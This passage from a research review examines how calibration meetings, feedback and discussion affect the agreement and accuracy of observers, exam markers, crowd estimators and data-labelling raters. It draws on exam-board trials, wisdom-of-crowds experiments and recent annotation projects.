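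Using a single trainer, as Wildman prefers, would make separate pairs more alike, which helps when several teams work on the same task, but everyone would then learn that trainer's mistakes. The best-supported remedy is to combine feedback from a partner with feedback from an answer key, as DeMaster and colleagues did. In their experiment, only this condition improved both kinds of agreement. It depends on a sound key, though, and Taplin and Reid's key shows that even a careful one can be the product of a conversation between two people.

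### From classrooms to rating work

The experiments were small. Wildman had sixteen observers, Taplin and Reid had eighteen, Reid and DeMaster had three pairs, and Wolfe and colleagues had four people. Most of the observers were students earning course credit or modest pay; Taplin and Reid paid $1.50 an hour. Professional raters who can lose their jobs over poor results may take more care between checks, but they also have a stronger reason to match whoever reviews them.

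The experiments were short as well. Wildman collected data over ten days, and agreement rose from 0.61 on the first two days of rating to 0.69 on the last two. She had expected it to fall, and thought it rose because the students had been trained too briefly and were still learning the code. Ten days is too short to show what happens to a team that meets every week for a year. Ellgring (1978), in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, complained that researchers still needed evidence of how much drift to expect and how to tell it apart from real changes in the observed behaviour. Videotapes help with the second problem, because observers can code the same tape again months later.

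The behaviours were also simple. Deciding whether a child has left a chair is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot's answer is "appropriately warm", a phrase from OpenAI's rater guide. The results may therefore be conservative, because if partners can develop their own reading of a code that specifies angles and minutes, a vaguer rule probably leaves more room for one. On the other hand, some of the observers' disagreement came from missing fleeting events they had to catch within 20 or 30 seconds, whereas a rater can reread a written answer.

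These researchers didn't vary the meeting itself, which is the biggest gap for this report. All of Wildman's students could discuss the categories in their training group, and DeMaster and colleagues varied what pairs learned about their scores. To measure how much a meeting contributes, researchers would have to hold one for some raters and not for others, and compare both groups with the same standard.

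## Trials of standardisation meetings for examiners

Researchers at British exam boards have run experiments of this kind. When thousands of candidates sit the same paper, a board divides their answers among many examiners, and a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on who reads the script. Boards therefore standardise their examiners before the main marking begins, often at a meeting much like a calibration session. According to Meadows and Billington's *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (2005), a principal examiner writes the question paper and the mark scheme, which serves as the examiners' guidelines, and settles the details with a few team leaders. The assistant examiners, who do most of the marking, then attend a meeting where the senior examiners explain the scheme. Many boards also give examiners some answers that senior examiners have already marked, which serve as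 an answer key. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), published by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reports that these typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner receives, and that the examiner doesn't know which they are.

Standardisation meetings suit experiments because researchers can give every examiner the same answers, mark scheme and written explanations, but invite only some of them to the meeting. Examiners also resemble professional raters more than the students who watched classrooms did, because examiners are paid to apply written rules to written answers.

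### Psychology examiners with and without a meeting

In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010) recruited 24 examiners to mark A-level psychology, an exam usually taken at 18. Twelve had marked other psychology papers, and twelve were new and had not yet marked any. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to attend a meeting. Two team leaders, one for short answers and one for essays, ran the training and marked all the test answers. The study measured accuracy as the average gap between an examiner's mark and the leader's, regardless of which was higher.

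The examiners first marked 50 answers to each short question and 25 to each essay question. They then read the leaders' explanation of the mark scheme, marked five practice answers to each question, and opened a sealed envelope containing the leaders' marks and reasons. Both groups then marked another five practice answers. The no-meeting group opened a second envelope, while the others travelled to Cambridge, where the leaders discussed the same answers with them, explained the correct marks, and gave them the written explanations at the end. Everyone then marked ten more practice answers and discussed them with the leaders by phone before marking a final batch that resembled the first.

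This training covered only half of the questions. The examiners also marked very similar questions, before and after, that nobody had explained to them.

| Questions | Covered in training? | Accuracy afterwards | Effect of adding the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 2 marks | Yes | Better | Slight benefit |
| Short answers, 2 marks | No | Better | No general benefit |
| Short answer, 4 marks | Yes | Worse | Larger loss for new examiners |
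| Short answer, 4 marks | No | Better | Very slight benefit |
| Essays, 12 marks | Yes | Better | None overall; smaller gain for new examiners |
| Essays, 12 marks | No | Better | Smaller gain |

Raikes and colleagues concluded that the benefit of the meeting was "variable, small and questionable", and that boards could reasonably look for cheaper methods. Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 18 significance tests and three of the seven positive results were only just significant.

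The result for the four-mark question is the most worrying, because training made examiners less accurate on it. Raikes and colleagues call it an anomaly and don't explain it. A harder final batch could have lowered everyone's accuracy, although the researchers had matched the batches by their original marks. But it wouldn't explain why new examiners who attended the meeting lost more accuracy than those who didn't. Perhaps the leader's explanation of the question didn't match how he or she marked it, and the newcomers who heard the explanation in person followed it most closely. This is only a guess, because it rests on one question and six newcomers at the meeting.

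It is also unclear how much of the general improvement came from the training. Every examiner received some form of it, so there was no untrained group to show how much examiners improve just by marking more answers. Accuracy rose even on most of the questions the training left out. Raikes and colleagues infer that the examiners had learned transferable skills, but the examiners had also practised on those questions in the first batch.

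The meeting might have added more under other conditions. The essays were factual and had a prescriptive mark scheme, the leaders weren't used to running standardisation, and everyone knew that the marks didn't count.

### Consensual and leader-imposed meetings

An earlier trial varied who decided how to interpret the mark scheme. *What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) reports the trial, and *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) gives a longer account. The researchers had 45 assistant examiners in GCSE History, an exam for 16-year-olds, mark a first sample of scripts. One group then attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided the interpretation. A second group settled it through discussion, and a third had no meeting. All the examiners had the mark scheme and some example scripts, according to the abstract on the website of AQA, one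 of the exam boards involved.

When the examiners marked a second sample, the three groups didn't differ significantly in consistency. The examiners may already have been consistent. All of them had marked another paper in the same History exam that summer, and Greatorex and colleagues suggest that this experience and a clear mark scheme were enough to make them consistent. The result is therefore weak evidence about newcomers. It also can't show whether one kind of meeting made a whole group stricter, because examiners who all become stricter together can still be consistent.

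The same researchers found a shift of this kind in a companion experiment on example scripts. Some English examiners received examples from the middle of each mark band (a range of marks that share one description), some received examples from the bottom, and some received none. The average size of the gap from the principal examiner's marks didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the examiners with mid-band examples marked more strictly than the rest.

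The two findings are compatible because the first measure ignores direction. An examiner who is one mark too generous on half the scripts and one mark too strict on the others has the same average gap as one who is always one mark too strict. Raikes and colleagues also used this measure, so they could have missed a slight shift in one direction that a meeting caused in everyone's marking. For data labeling, the finding means that whoever chooses the practice items for a calibration session can shift the whole rater pool's verdicts, even if nobody argues for a stricter reading.

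Examiners like the meetings. In a survey after the History trial, 35 of them rated the usefulness of standardisation meetings at 6.25 out of 7 on average, the same as their rating of the mark scheme. One wrote, "I felt I was marking more consistently and with more confidence after the meeting". But whether examiners like a process is a poor guide to whether it improves their marking. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability*, a 2014 report by the consultancy AlphaPlus, cites a study by the language-testing researcher Ute Knoch in which about 70% of markers either liked feedback that hadn't helped them or disliked feedback that had. Greatorex and colleagues nevertheless warn against abolishing meetings just because an experiment found no effect.

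In *What makes AS marking reliable?*, Greatorex and Bell (2008) tried to separate the effects of meetings from those of written and personal feedback. Each of their biology examiners received two of three treatments: a meeting, personal feedback on their own marking, or feedback written in advance. Most combinations reduced the size of marking errors, but a meeting on its own did little for these experienced examiners. Both kinds of feedback worked only some of the time. The groups had differed in consistency from the start, so the treatments were hard to rank.

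Newcomers may gain more from standardisation meetings than experienced examiners do. Greatorex, Nádas and colleagues (2007) compared experienced maths and physics examiners with graduates who had never taught or examined. On questions that required more complex judgments, the graduates improved much more after a meeting. But the experiment didn't show that the graduates needed a meeting, since written explanations might have helped them just as much.

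### Group discussion and private study

The trial most like commercial rating work took place at a scoring centre in the US state of Georgia. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to two kinds of training, and 62 finished. Both groups studied the same example essays, with notes explaining each score, and then scored practice essays. Raters in one group worked alone and each met one-on-one with a trainer twice. Raters in the other discussed the example and practice essays in three trainer-led groups of about ten.

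Everyone then scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions such as grammar. The standard came from four experts rather than a single leader. They had scored the essays independently, and Raczynski used only essays on which at least three of them agreed.

Discussion made no general difference in Raczynski's trial, although Raczynski had expected it to help, particularly with difficult essays. Raters who trained in a group and those who trained alone both matched the experts' score a little over 70% of the time. Group training took nine hours, while most of those who trained alone finished in six.

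The one clear exception went against his prediction. On organisation, raters who had trained in groups lost more accuracy when the experts themselves had disagreed about an essay. Converted to percentages, Raczynski's estimates are:

| Scores for organisation that matched the experts' | Trained alone | Trained in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Experts unanimous | 80% | 83% |
| Experts one point apart | 69% | 66% |

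This pattern deserves attention because calibration sessions are supposed to help most with disputed cases. But the differences were small and only just significant, and the pattern didn't appear for the other three qualities. Raczynski also left out essays on which the experts were evenly split, which removed some of the cases that raters would be most likely to argue about.

The trial also does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because Raczynski calculated that it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a small difference. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it is based on treating the raters as independent. If people who discuss essays together develop a shared reading, as Wildman's pairs of observers did, three discussion groups provide much less evidence than thirty separate raters.

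Other comparisons found similar results. AlphaPlus describes a study by Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010) of American essay scoring, in which face-to-face training took about three times as long as online training, with no significant difference in quality. Chamberlain and Taylor (2010) found that History examiners improved about equally with either method, and suspected that the examiners were already too good to improve much.

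Almost all of these experiments tested a single round of training. AlphaPlus found only one study that followed markers over several rounds of an exam, and that study had no face-to-face group. The trials therefore can't show whether regular meetings make a group drift.

### Discussion of disputed scores

Some studies do favour contact between raters. Meadows and Billington report an experiment by Breland and Jones (1988) in which examiners scored students' essays either together at a conference or separately at home. Reliability was 0.75 at the conference and averaged 0.62 at home. However, the conference examiners also received training on the essay topics, and table leaders monitored their work, while those at home had only written instructions sent by post. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of talking, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy.

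Better evidence comes from studies in which raters who have given an essay different scores discuss it and agree on one. Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017), in *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*, note that this method is popular where money is short because it doesn't require a third rater. Ahmadi, in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, cites research by Johnson and colleagues (2005) in which the scores agreed through discussion matched experts' scores better than averages of the raters' original scores did.

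Discussion could not have beaten the average if the raters had only averaged their scores, as in DeGroot's model. One rater may have noticed something in the essay that the other missed, or remembered a rule that the other had forgotten. Meadows and Billington describe a similar argument by Massey and Foulkes (1994) that reconciling two marks is likely to work better than averaging them, because the examiners can use more of what each has seen.

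The advantage doesn't always appear. Dracup (1997), also cited by Meadows and Billington, found that marks agreed by two examiners of psychology undergraduates were almost identical to the simple averages of their separate marks. Ahmadi describes the results of such studies as mixed.

Settling one essay's score is also different from improving the scores raters later give alone. Johnson and colleagues' result supports using discussion to set the verdicts in an answer key, provided the raters record blind verdicts first, but it doesn't show that the raters judged the next essay any better. Ahmadi looked for this kind of learning among five raters of spoken English and found that discussion helped them rate more easily, quickly and confidently, and understand the criteria better. That evidence is qualitative, though, and the History examiners' confidence is a reason to treat it cautiously.

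### Accuracy measured against the trainer

The accuracy scores in the 2010 psychology trial have a further weakness, because the team leaders who trained the examiners also supplied the marks that counted as correct. If an essay deserves 8 out of 12 but the leader gives it 6, an examiner who gave it 8 before the training and 6 afterwards would appear two marks more accurate, despite having become two marks less accurate. Raikes and colleagues acknowledge that each reference mark came from a single leader who may not have been typical.

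This weakness casts more doubt on the general improvement after training than on the comparison between the groups, since everyone learned from the same leaders. A meeting run by the leader probably also makes it easier to copy the leader's marks, which would have made the meeting look better than it was, yet its measured benefit was small. But if the examiners at the meeting had reached a better reading than the leader's through discussion, they would have scored worse on this measure. The essay results could therefore mean that those examiners marked less well, or only that they marked less like the leader.

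Exam boards usually accept the senior examiner's mark because of that person's rank. Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Seeds of Doubt*, an analysis of pre-marked answers, treats it as the gold standard for this reason. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, is more careful, reserving the word "accuracy" for cases where the principal examiner's mark can legitimately count as correct. He suggests limiting the term to questions worth roughly three marks or fewer. By that rule, the psychology trial measured accuracy only on its two-mark questions, and its essay results showed agreement with one experienced examiner.

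Having several seniors decide together doesn't fully solve the problem. *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* (Curcin, 2010) notes that group dynamics could influence the marks a panel settles on. A second senior's opinion also isn't independent if they can see the first mark. Meadows and Billington cite a 1979 study by Murphy in which the correlation between markings of the same scripts was about 0.95 when earlier marks and comments were visible, but about 0.85 when Murphy had removed them.

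The leaders' own marking can be tested against evidence from outside the marking process. In *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, Benton (2019) used candidates' results in their other exams, reasoning that better marks on one paper should, on average, correlate more closely with those results. Across 724 papers, the official marks from senior examiners had an average correlation of 0.761 with candidates' other results, compared with 0.778 for the average mark from a group of assistant examiners. The gap was wider outside science, maths and languages, at 0.744 against 0.771. A senior examiner did better than any one assistant and slightly better than two, but the combined marks of three or more assistants tended to do better than the senior examiner's.

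One objection is that assistants might reward general signs of ability, such as fluent writing, which would also predict a candidate's other results. Benton considers this far-fetched. It is somewhat plausible for essays, but greater accuracy is the simpler explanation, because averaging removes the errors that differ between examiners. The assistants had all learned the principal examiner's approach before they started. If the training had made them mark exactly as the principal examiner did, their average could not have done better, so they must have kept some independent judgment.

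Benton proposes that when the assistants as a group disagree with an official mark, their average could replace it, even without the principal examiner's consent. He notes that principal examiners who review such marks are sometimes unwilling to change their minds. In the averaging model, such a leader would eventually draw everyone else to the leader's reading. Replacing the official mark is a reasonable safeguard if the assistants mark blind and their errors remain largely independent, but it would not protect against an error they all learned in the same meeting.

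Benton's method can't detect every shared error either. A correlation depends on candidates' marks relative to one another, so it stays the same if every examiner becomes two marks stricter on every script. A board would need to have scripts from earlier years marked again to detect that change.

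## Experiments on how discussion changes judgment

The examiner trials compared whole training packages, so they show little about the effect of discussion itself. Psychologists have studied discussion separately by recording what people think, letting them learn what others think, and then asking again. If the question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether the group moved closer to the truth or its members only moved closer to each other.

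### Learning other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the last two. They couldn't talk, and they earned money only for accuracy, so nobody gained by matching the others.

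In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students who saw other people's answers moved their own much closer together, but the error of the group's average didn't fall significantly. These students also grew more confident than those who didn't see others' answers. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine a crowd's accuracy.

However, a group's error and its members' errors are different things. Lorenz and colleagues cite an identity that connects them, with every term measured in squared distances:

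average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average, 11, is off by 1. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 10.5 and 11.5. The average is still 11, so the group is no better, but the average squared error of the individual guesses has dropped from 26 to 1.25. In the Zurich experiment, the spread fell sharply and the group's error didn't rise, so the students must have become more accurate on average, and some of their extra confidence was deserved.

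In the example, convergence can also mislead people outside the group. An outsider who saw 6 and 16 would know that the answer was uncertain and would have a range that included the true answer, while one who saw 10.5 and 11.5 would probably feel sure of a range that excluded it. Lorenz and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the truth's position shifted from the middle of the group's estimates towards the edge. A manager who takes close agreement after a calibration session as a sign of certainty could make the same mistake.

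The kind of summary people see also affects how their judgments change. The true number of murders was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but a few very high guesses pulled the average up to 838. Seeing an average of this kind led students to raise their mostly low guesses, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. A moderator who opens a session with the average score could also shift a group in a direction that nobody has argued for.

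### Equal influence and one dominant member

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether it matters who sees whose answers. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others between rounds, so everyone had equal influence. In other groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. People in a control group saw no one else's answers.

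The table gives the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| What people saw | Error at first | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person who pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person who pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Groups whose members had equal influence improved in 12 of 13 trials. The gain was modest for the group but larger for individuals, whose average error fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

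The group's error fell because people differed in how much they revised their answers. Averaging with equal weights would have left it unchanged. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger errors tended to revise more (a correlation of 0.25), so the more accurate people had more influence. In the averaging model, members who refuse to move determine the group's answer whether or not they are right, but in this experiment the people who moved least were somewhat more likely to be right.

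When a group had a central person, the result depended on luck. That person pulled the group away from the truth in 27 of 57 estimates. Choosing someone with a good record would hardly have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another. Rating skill is probably more stable than accuracy was here, but Benton's comparison of senior examiners with groups of assistants is still a reason not to let one senior person settle every dispute.

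The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also found a slight fall in group error, and their groups of 12 made a small gain harder to detect. But groups don't always gain. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, groups with equal influence converged on the average of their first answers, although individuals again improved. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the result depends on how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on the structure of influence.

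If most people's first estimates are wrong in the same direction, sharing them can make it riskier to rely on the group. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that people in such a group move towards its most common answers, so their estimates cluster more tightly around a value that may be far from the truth.

### Several small discussions

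People in those experiments exchanged only numbers, whereas raters in a calibration session can give reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first wrote answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

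The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete records. The average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. On questions that people hadn't discussed, the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on the second attempt, so answering twice wasn't enough to explain the gain.

The groups seem to have done more than average their guesses. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those from any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, including the mean, the median and following the most confident person. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, they asked how each group had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, averaging 7.7 out of 10, but following whoever sounded most confident came second, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question.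 People may also flatter themselves in such reports.

The answers of one or two groups were no better than the averages of five or ten separate people. The benefit came from combining several discussions. Talking brought the answers within each group closer together but pushed the groups' averages further apart, much as Wildman's pairs of observers agreed more with their partners than with anyone else. Averaging the final answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the final answers of whole groups.

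This favours calibrating a rater pool in several small sessions rather than one large one, as long as the groups stay separate until they have recorded their verdicts. If the same moderator led every group to the same interpretation, the groups' errors would no longer cancel out.

Researchers disagree about whether discussion works better than exchanging numerical estimates. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that discussion improved estimates while written feedback didn't, but their groups answered more than once and people working alone answered only once, so practice may explain the gain. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that the findings seem contradictory because researchers expect one method always to be better, when the result depends on how influence is distributed. People can share their reasons in a discussion, but a talkative person can take up most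 of the time.

### Norms that outlast the people who set them

A calibration session is supposed to affect later work, so it matters how long a shared judgment lasts. In classic experiments from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif used an illusion in which, in a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. He asked people how far the light had moved. People who judged alone each settled into their own range, while people who judged aloud together converged on a common range. The group members kept to that range when they later judged alone.

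People who had first judged alone also converged once they joined a group, but less closely than people who had started in one. This is some of the most direct evidence that, besides leaving a record, a blind verdict seems to make people less ready to give up their judgment.

Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*, used the same illusion to test whether a false norm could persist after the people who introduced it had left. They placed confederates in small groups to report far more movement than people normally see, then replaced the members one at a time, starting with the confederates. The exaggerated estimates persisted for several generations after the last confederate had left, among people who had never met one, but shrank as new members arrived and eventually returned to the usual level.

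The decay makes sense if newcomers combine what the group says with what they see for themselves. If each generation moves three-quarters of the way from its own perception to the inherited norm, less than a quarter of the original exaggeration remains after five generations. A rater pool with high turnover might lose a mistaken reading in the same way, but only if the reading passes by word of mouth. Once someone writes it into the guidelines or the answer key, every newcomer receives it unchanged.

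Feedback changes what a group passes on to new members. In another experiment with replacement members, groups of four chose between solving anagrams on red cards and on blue cards, which paid differently. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. Over 10 to 15 generations, the groups developed traditions that tended towards the better-paid choice, and these traditions were stronger when earnings depended more on the choice. Sherif's participants had no feedback showing that the light was still.

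A group's own members can also change its norms. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which groups of 20 to 30 people settled on a name for an image. A committed minority of about a fifth could then overturn that name. Any name would have worked as long as everyone used it, so people had no reason to defend the old one on its merits. Raters whose managers reward them mainly for matching their colleagues are in a similar position.

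### Crowd workers who argued over labels

The closest experiments to a calibration session come from crowdsourcing, where researchers paid online workers to discuss labels they disagreed about. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), workers followed detailed rules to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Under those rules, a national official lives in the country she serves, but a city official doesn't necessarily live in the city. Workers passed a test, labelled every item alone, and then chatted one-on-one with someone who had chosen the opposite answer. A comparison group instead read a single written argument for the opposite answer.

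Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who chatted and by 6.8 among those who read one argument. On a second task, a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, chatting raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The changed verdicts were therefore, on balance, corrections. The puzzle result comes from only 12 workers, and the researchers designed each puzzle to have a single best answer that a good argument could demonstrate.

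Chen and colleagues also read the chats to see why people changed their minds. On the rule-based task, 79% of changes came from being convinced by an argument, 18% from learning something about the rules, and 3% from settling what a question meant. Some workers openly reused reasoning from an earlier partner, in 16% of the rule-based discussions that ended in the right answer and 10% of the successful puzzle discussions. A good interpretation can spread this way beyond the people who first discussed it, and a persuasive mistake could too.

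It is less clear whether the workers labelled better afterwards, which is the main purpose of a calibration session. On four new items that they answered alone, workers who had chatted scored 73.9%, compared with 69.3% for those who had read arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither. The differences weren't statistically significant, though four items are too few to rule out a useful effect. Like the examiner trials, this one gives much better support for using discussion to settle disputed items than for using it to train people. Discussion also took longer, with an average of 225 seconds of worker time per chat, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument.

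Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared the same rule-based task with a more subjective one, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic. They recruited 316 workers for the discussions. Workers first labelled items alone, then joined text chats in groups of three where one member had disagreed with the other two, though some groups lost a member. Each worker then gave a final verdict privately and could call the item "irresolvable".

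On the rule-based items with known answers, discussion made individual workers significantly more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from the reasons people exchanged, since neither looking at the item again nor learning who had disagreed helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result for human judges in groups of three or four.

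Disputes were more likely to stay unresolved when workers attributed them to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Schaekermann and colleagues estimated that the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower if everyone in a group called the item a matter of taste than if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called an item subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

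Groups were also more likely to agree, and to agree on the right answer, when one member wrote much more than the others. This may not contradict Becker and colleagues' finding about dominant members, because they chose the central person at random, whereas people in a chat choose how much to write, and someone who can point to the relevant rule has more to say. Easy disputes may also explain both the agreement and the uneven writing, since they may need only one explanation and a short reply. The result on correct answers was only just significant, so it is a weak reason to let one person lead.

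In the 136 groups tested, where two workers faced one dissenter, discussion ended with the majority's verdict about as often as not. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their method discouraged people from following the majority blindly. The test is too coarse to show that, because it counts unresolved disputes together with those the dissenter won.

### From quantities to judgments of quality and harm

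In that experiment, workers settled disputes over sarcasm about as often as disputes over where someone lived. The rate was slightly higher for sarcasm, but the difference wasn't significant. Yet workers on the sarcasm task complained that nobody had told them what counted as sarcastic. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a question had an answer. Pay may have encouraged agreement, since workers could earn a bonus on a disputed item only if the whole group chose the expert's verdict.

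Rating work covers the whole range between these tasks. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer breaks a specific written rule is like deciding whether a sentence meets the definition of living somewhere, because one rater can show another the words that settle it. Deciding whether the answer is "appropriately warm" is closer to judging sarcasm, or even the apparent movement of Sherif's light. Lorenz and colleagues thought people would probably follow one another more on questions without a correct answer, but their experiment didn't test this.

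Judgments of harm may also be harder to change. One experiment either added context to the most uncertain items or had people discuss them. Disagreement on the worst tenth of items fell by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11.2% when they rated how toxic online comments were. Neither figure measures whether the new ratings were better.

When people estimate quantities, their errors often fall on both sides of the truth and cancel. Errors in many ratings lean the same way instead. For example, most raters may consider blunt answers rude when they aren't rude under the guidelines. Confidence is also a more useful guide for quantities, because people who are sure of a numerical estimate, or slow to change it, tend to be more accurate. For a choice between two verdicts, Koriat (2012) found that confident people tend to be right only when the popular answer is right.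 A group that defers to confidence on a yes-or-no question about harm could therefore entrench a common mistake.

The experiments that improved accuracy had safeguards that many meetings lack. Lorenz, Becker, Navajas, Chen, Schaekermann and their colleagues recorded people's own answers before any contact. Schaekermann and colleagues also gave workers pseudonyms and hid the final verdicts until everyone had submitted one. Anonymity probably matters, because Deutsch and Gerard (1955) found that people conformed less to a group's wrong answers when they couldn't see one another.

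None of these crowd experiments gave one participant authority over another. Lorenz and colleagues excluded leaders and persuasion to keep the influence mild, and the crowd workers were strangers who would probably never meet again. In a calibration session, by contrast, the person arguing for a stricter reading may also decide who keeps working on the project.

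## What annotation projects and workplaces have recorded

Labelling projects and employers work with deadlines, guidelines and bosses, which most experiments leave out. Some have recorded people's judgments before and after meetings held to align them. These records seldom include a comparison group that didn't meet, so they rarely prove that a meeting caused a change. They do show whether agreement and correctness rose together, and what happened to judgments that still differed.

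### Closer agreement under a new rule

Raters can agree well with one another while disagreeing with a project's existing labels. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives. For each pair, a rater decides whether the two directives concern the same policy. If they do, the rater says whether the later directive continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. If they don't, the rater labels the pair "irrelevant".

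The first labels followed a loose instruction to call a pair of directives irrelevant only if their subjects clearly differed. Chang and colleagues later counted a pair as related only if both directives belonged to the same programme, regime or initiative. Two cities' separate rules on piped gas, for example, no longer qualified. Two new raters then studied a guide to the stricter rule and 90 worked examples, and each labelled 30 further pairs blind.

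| Comparison on the 30 pairs | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| New raters with each other | 20 | 0.519 |
| First new rater with the original labels | 5 | 0.038 |
| Second new rater with the original labels | 4 | 0.008 |

All 30 pairs were originally labeled related, but the new raters called about half of them related. A manager who checked only whether the two raters agreed with each other would have been fairly satisfied, though both raters would have failed if the original labels had been used as an answer key. The test exaggerates the gap between the original labels and the new ones, because 16 of the 30 pairs were borderline cases on which the two rules give different answers.

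The stricter rule probably explains this better than anything the new raters learned in training. Before the training material existed, two other experts each applied the rule to 119 pairs. One called only 36 of them related, and the other only 40. They agreed with each other on whether a pair was related 88% of the time, but with the original labels less than half the time.

The effect of the training is harder to judge, because Chang and colleagues designed the test to run before and after it but report only the scores from afterwards. The new raters reached a kappa of 0.519, about the same as the 0.527 the earlier pair reached without the training, though the earlier pair had an easier set.

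In a few cases there is outside evidence that the new raters were right. Chang and colleagues checked the benchmark for pairs of directives from different jurisdictions and changed 60 labels to irrelevant, because one city can't revise another city's policy. Three of those pairs were in the 30-pair test, and both new raters had already called all three irrelevant. Three pairs is very little evidence, but it is independent of the raters' agreement because the check was based on who had issued each directive.

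The choice of rule also affected which AI model looked better. Chang and colleagues trained a model on the original labels, and it matched them far more closely than OpenAI's GPT-5 did (kappas of 0.524 and 0.256). On 117 pairs that one person had relabelled under the stricter rule, GPT-5 scored higher, at 0.255 against 0.113 for the trained model. That sample had many borderline pairs and only one rater, so the exact figures mean little. Chang and colleagues describe the trained model as reaching the "human ceiling" because two people agreed with each other at 0.527, but those two people were using the strict rule, and the model's 0.524 measures its agreement with labels made under the loose one.

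When a meeting changes the rule, the meeting's effect is hard to measure. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) needed human verdicts on 120 customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings or shop orders. The two raters, Im and a product manager at the same company, separately judged every conversation on three questions. They had the most trouble with whether the agent had complied with the company's policy. In one meeting, they decided that an agent had complied if everything was in order at the end, even if it had made a mistake and corrected it. They then separately judged all 120 conversations on that question again.

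| Did the agent comply with the policy? | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 49% | 63% |
| Kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Percentage agreement rose but kappa didn't, because both raters now answered "compliant" more often and would have matched more often by luck. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to one verdict being very common, nearly doubled. A project could therefore present the same meeting as a clear success or as no help, depending on which statistic it reported. Im had committed beforehand to reporting both statistics, and didn't hold further meetings to raise the number.

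These figures don't show whether the raters became better at judging compliance, because the meeting changed the definition of compliance. The new rule also makes the agents look better, since one that broke the policy and then repaired the damage could fail in the first round and pass in the second for the same conversation. Im recorded the amendment and kept both sets of verdicts, so readers can account for the change.

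### Agreement and correctness from week to week

Both of those projects measured agreement only once or twice. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) followed raters for about three months in *Annotating the Annotators*. The raters, who worked for two companies, looked for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, in 10,000 memes. Two raters labelled each meme separately and then met a third person, the consolidator, to agree on the final labels. Every week an expert in argumentation relabelled 100 finished memes, reported the errors, and met the team to discuss them.

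In the larger team, raters who agreed more with each other in a given week didn't reliably match the expert's labels more closely. The correlations were low and not statistically significant. Bassi and colleagues had only about a dozen weekly figures, so they could have missed a moderate link, but a manager watching the same figures would have had no better evidence of one.

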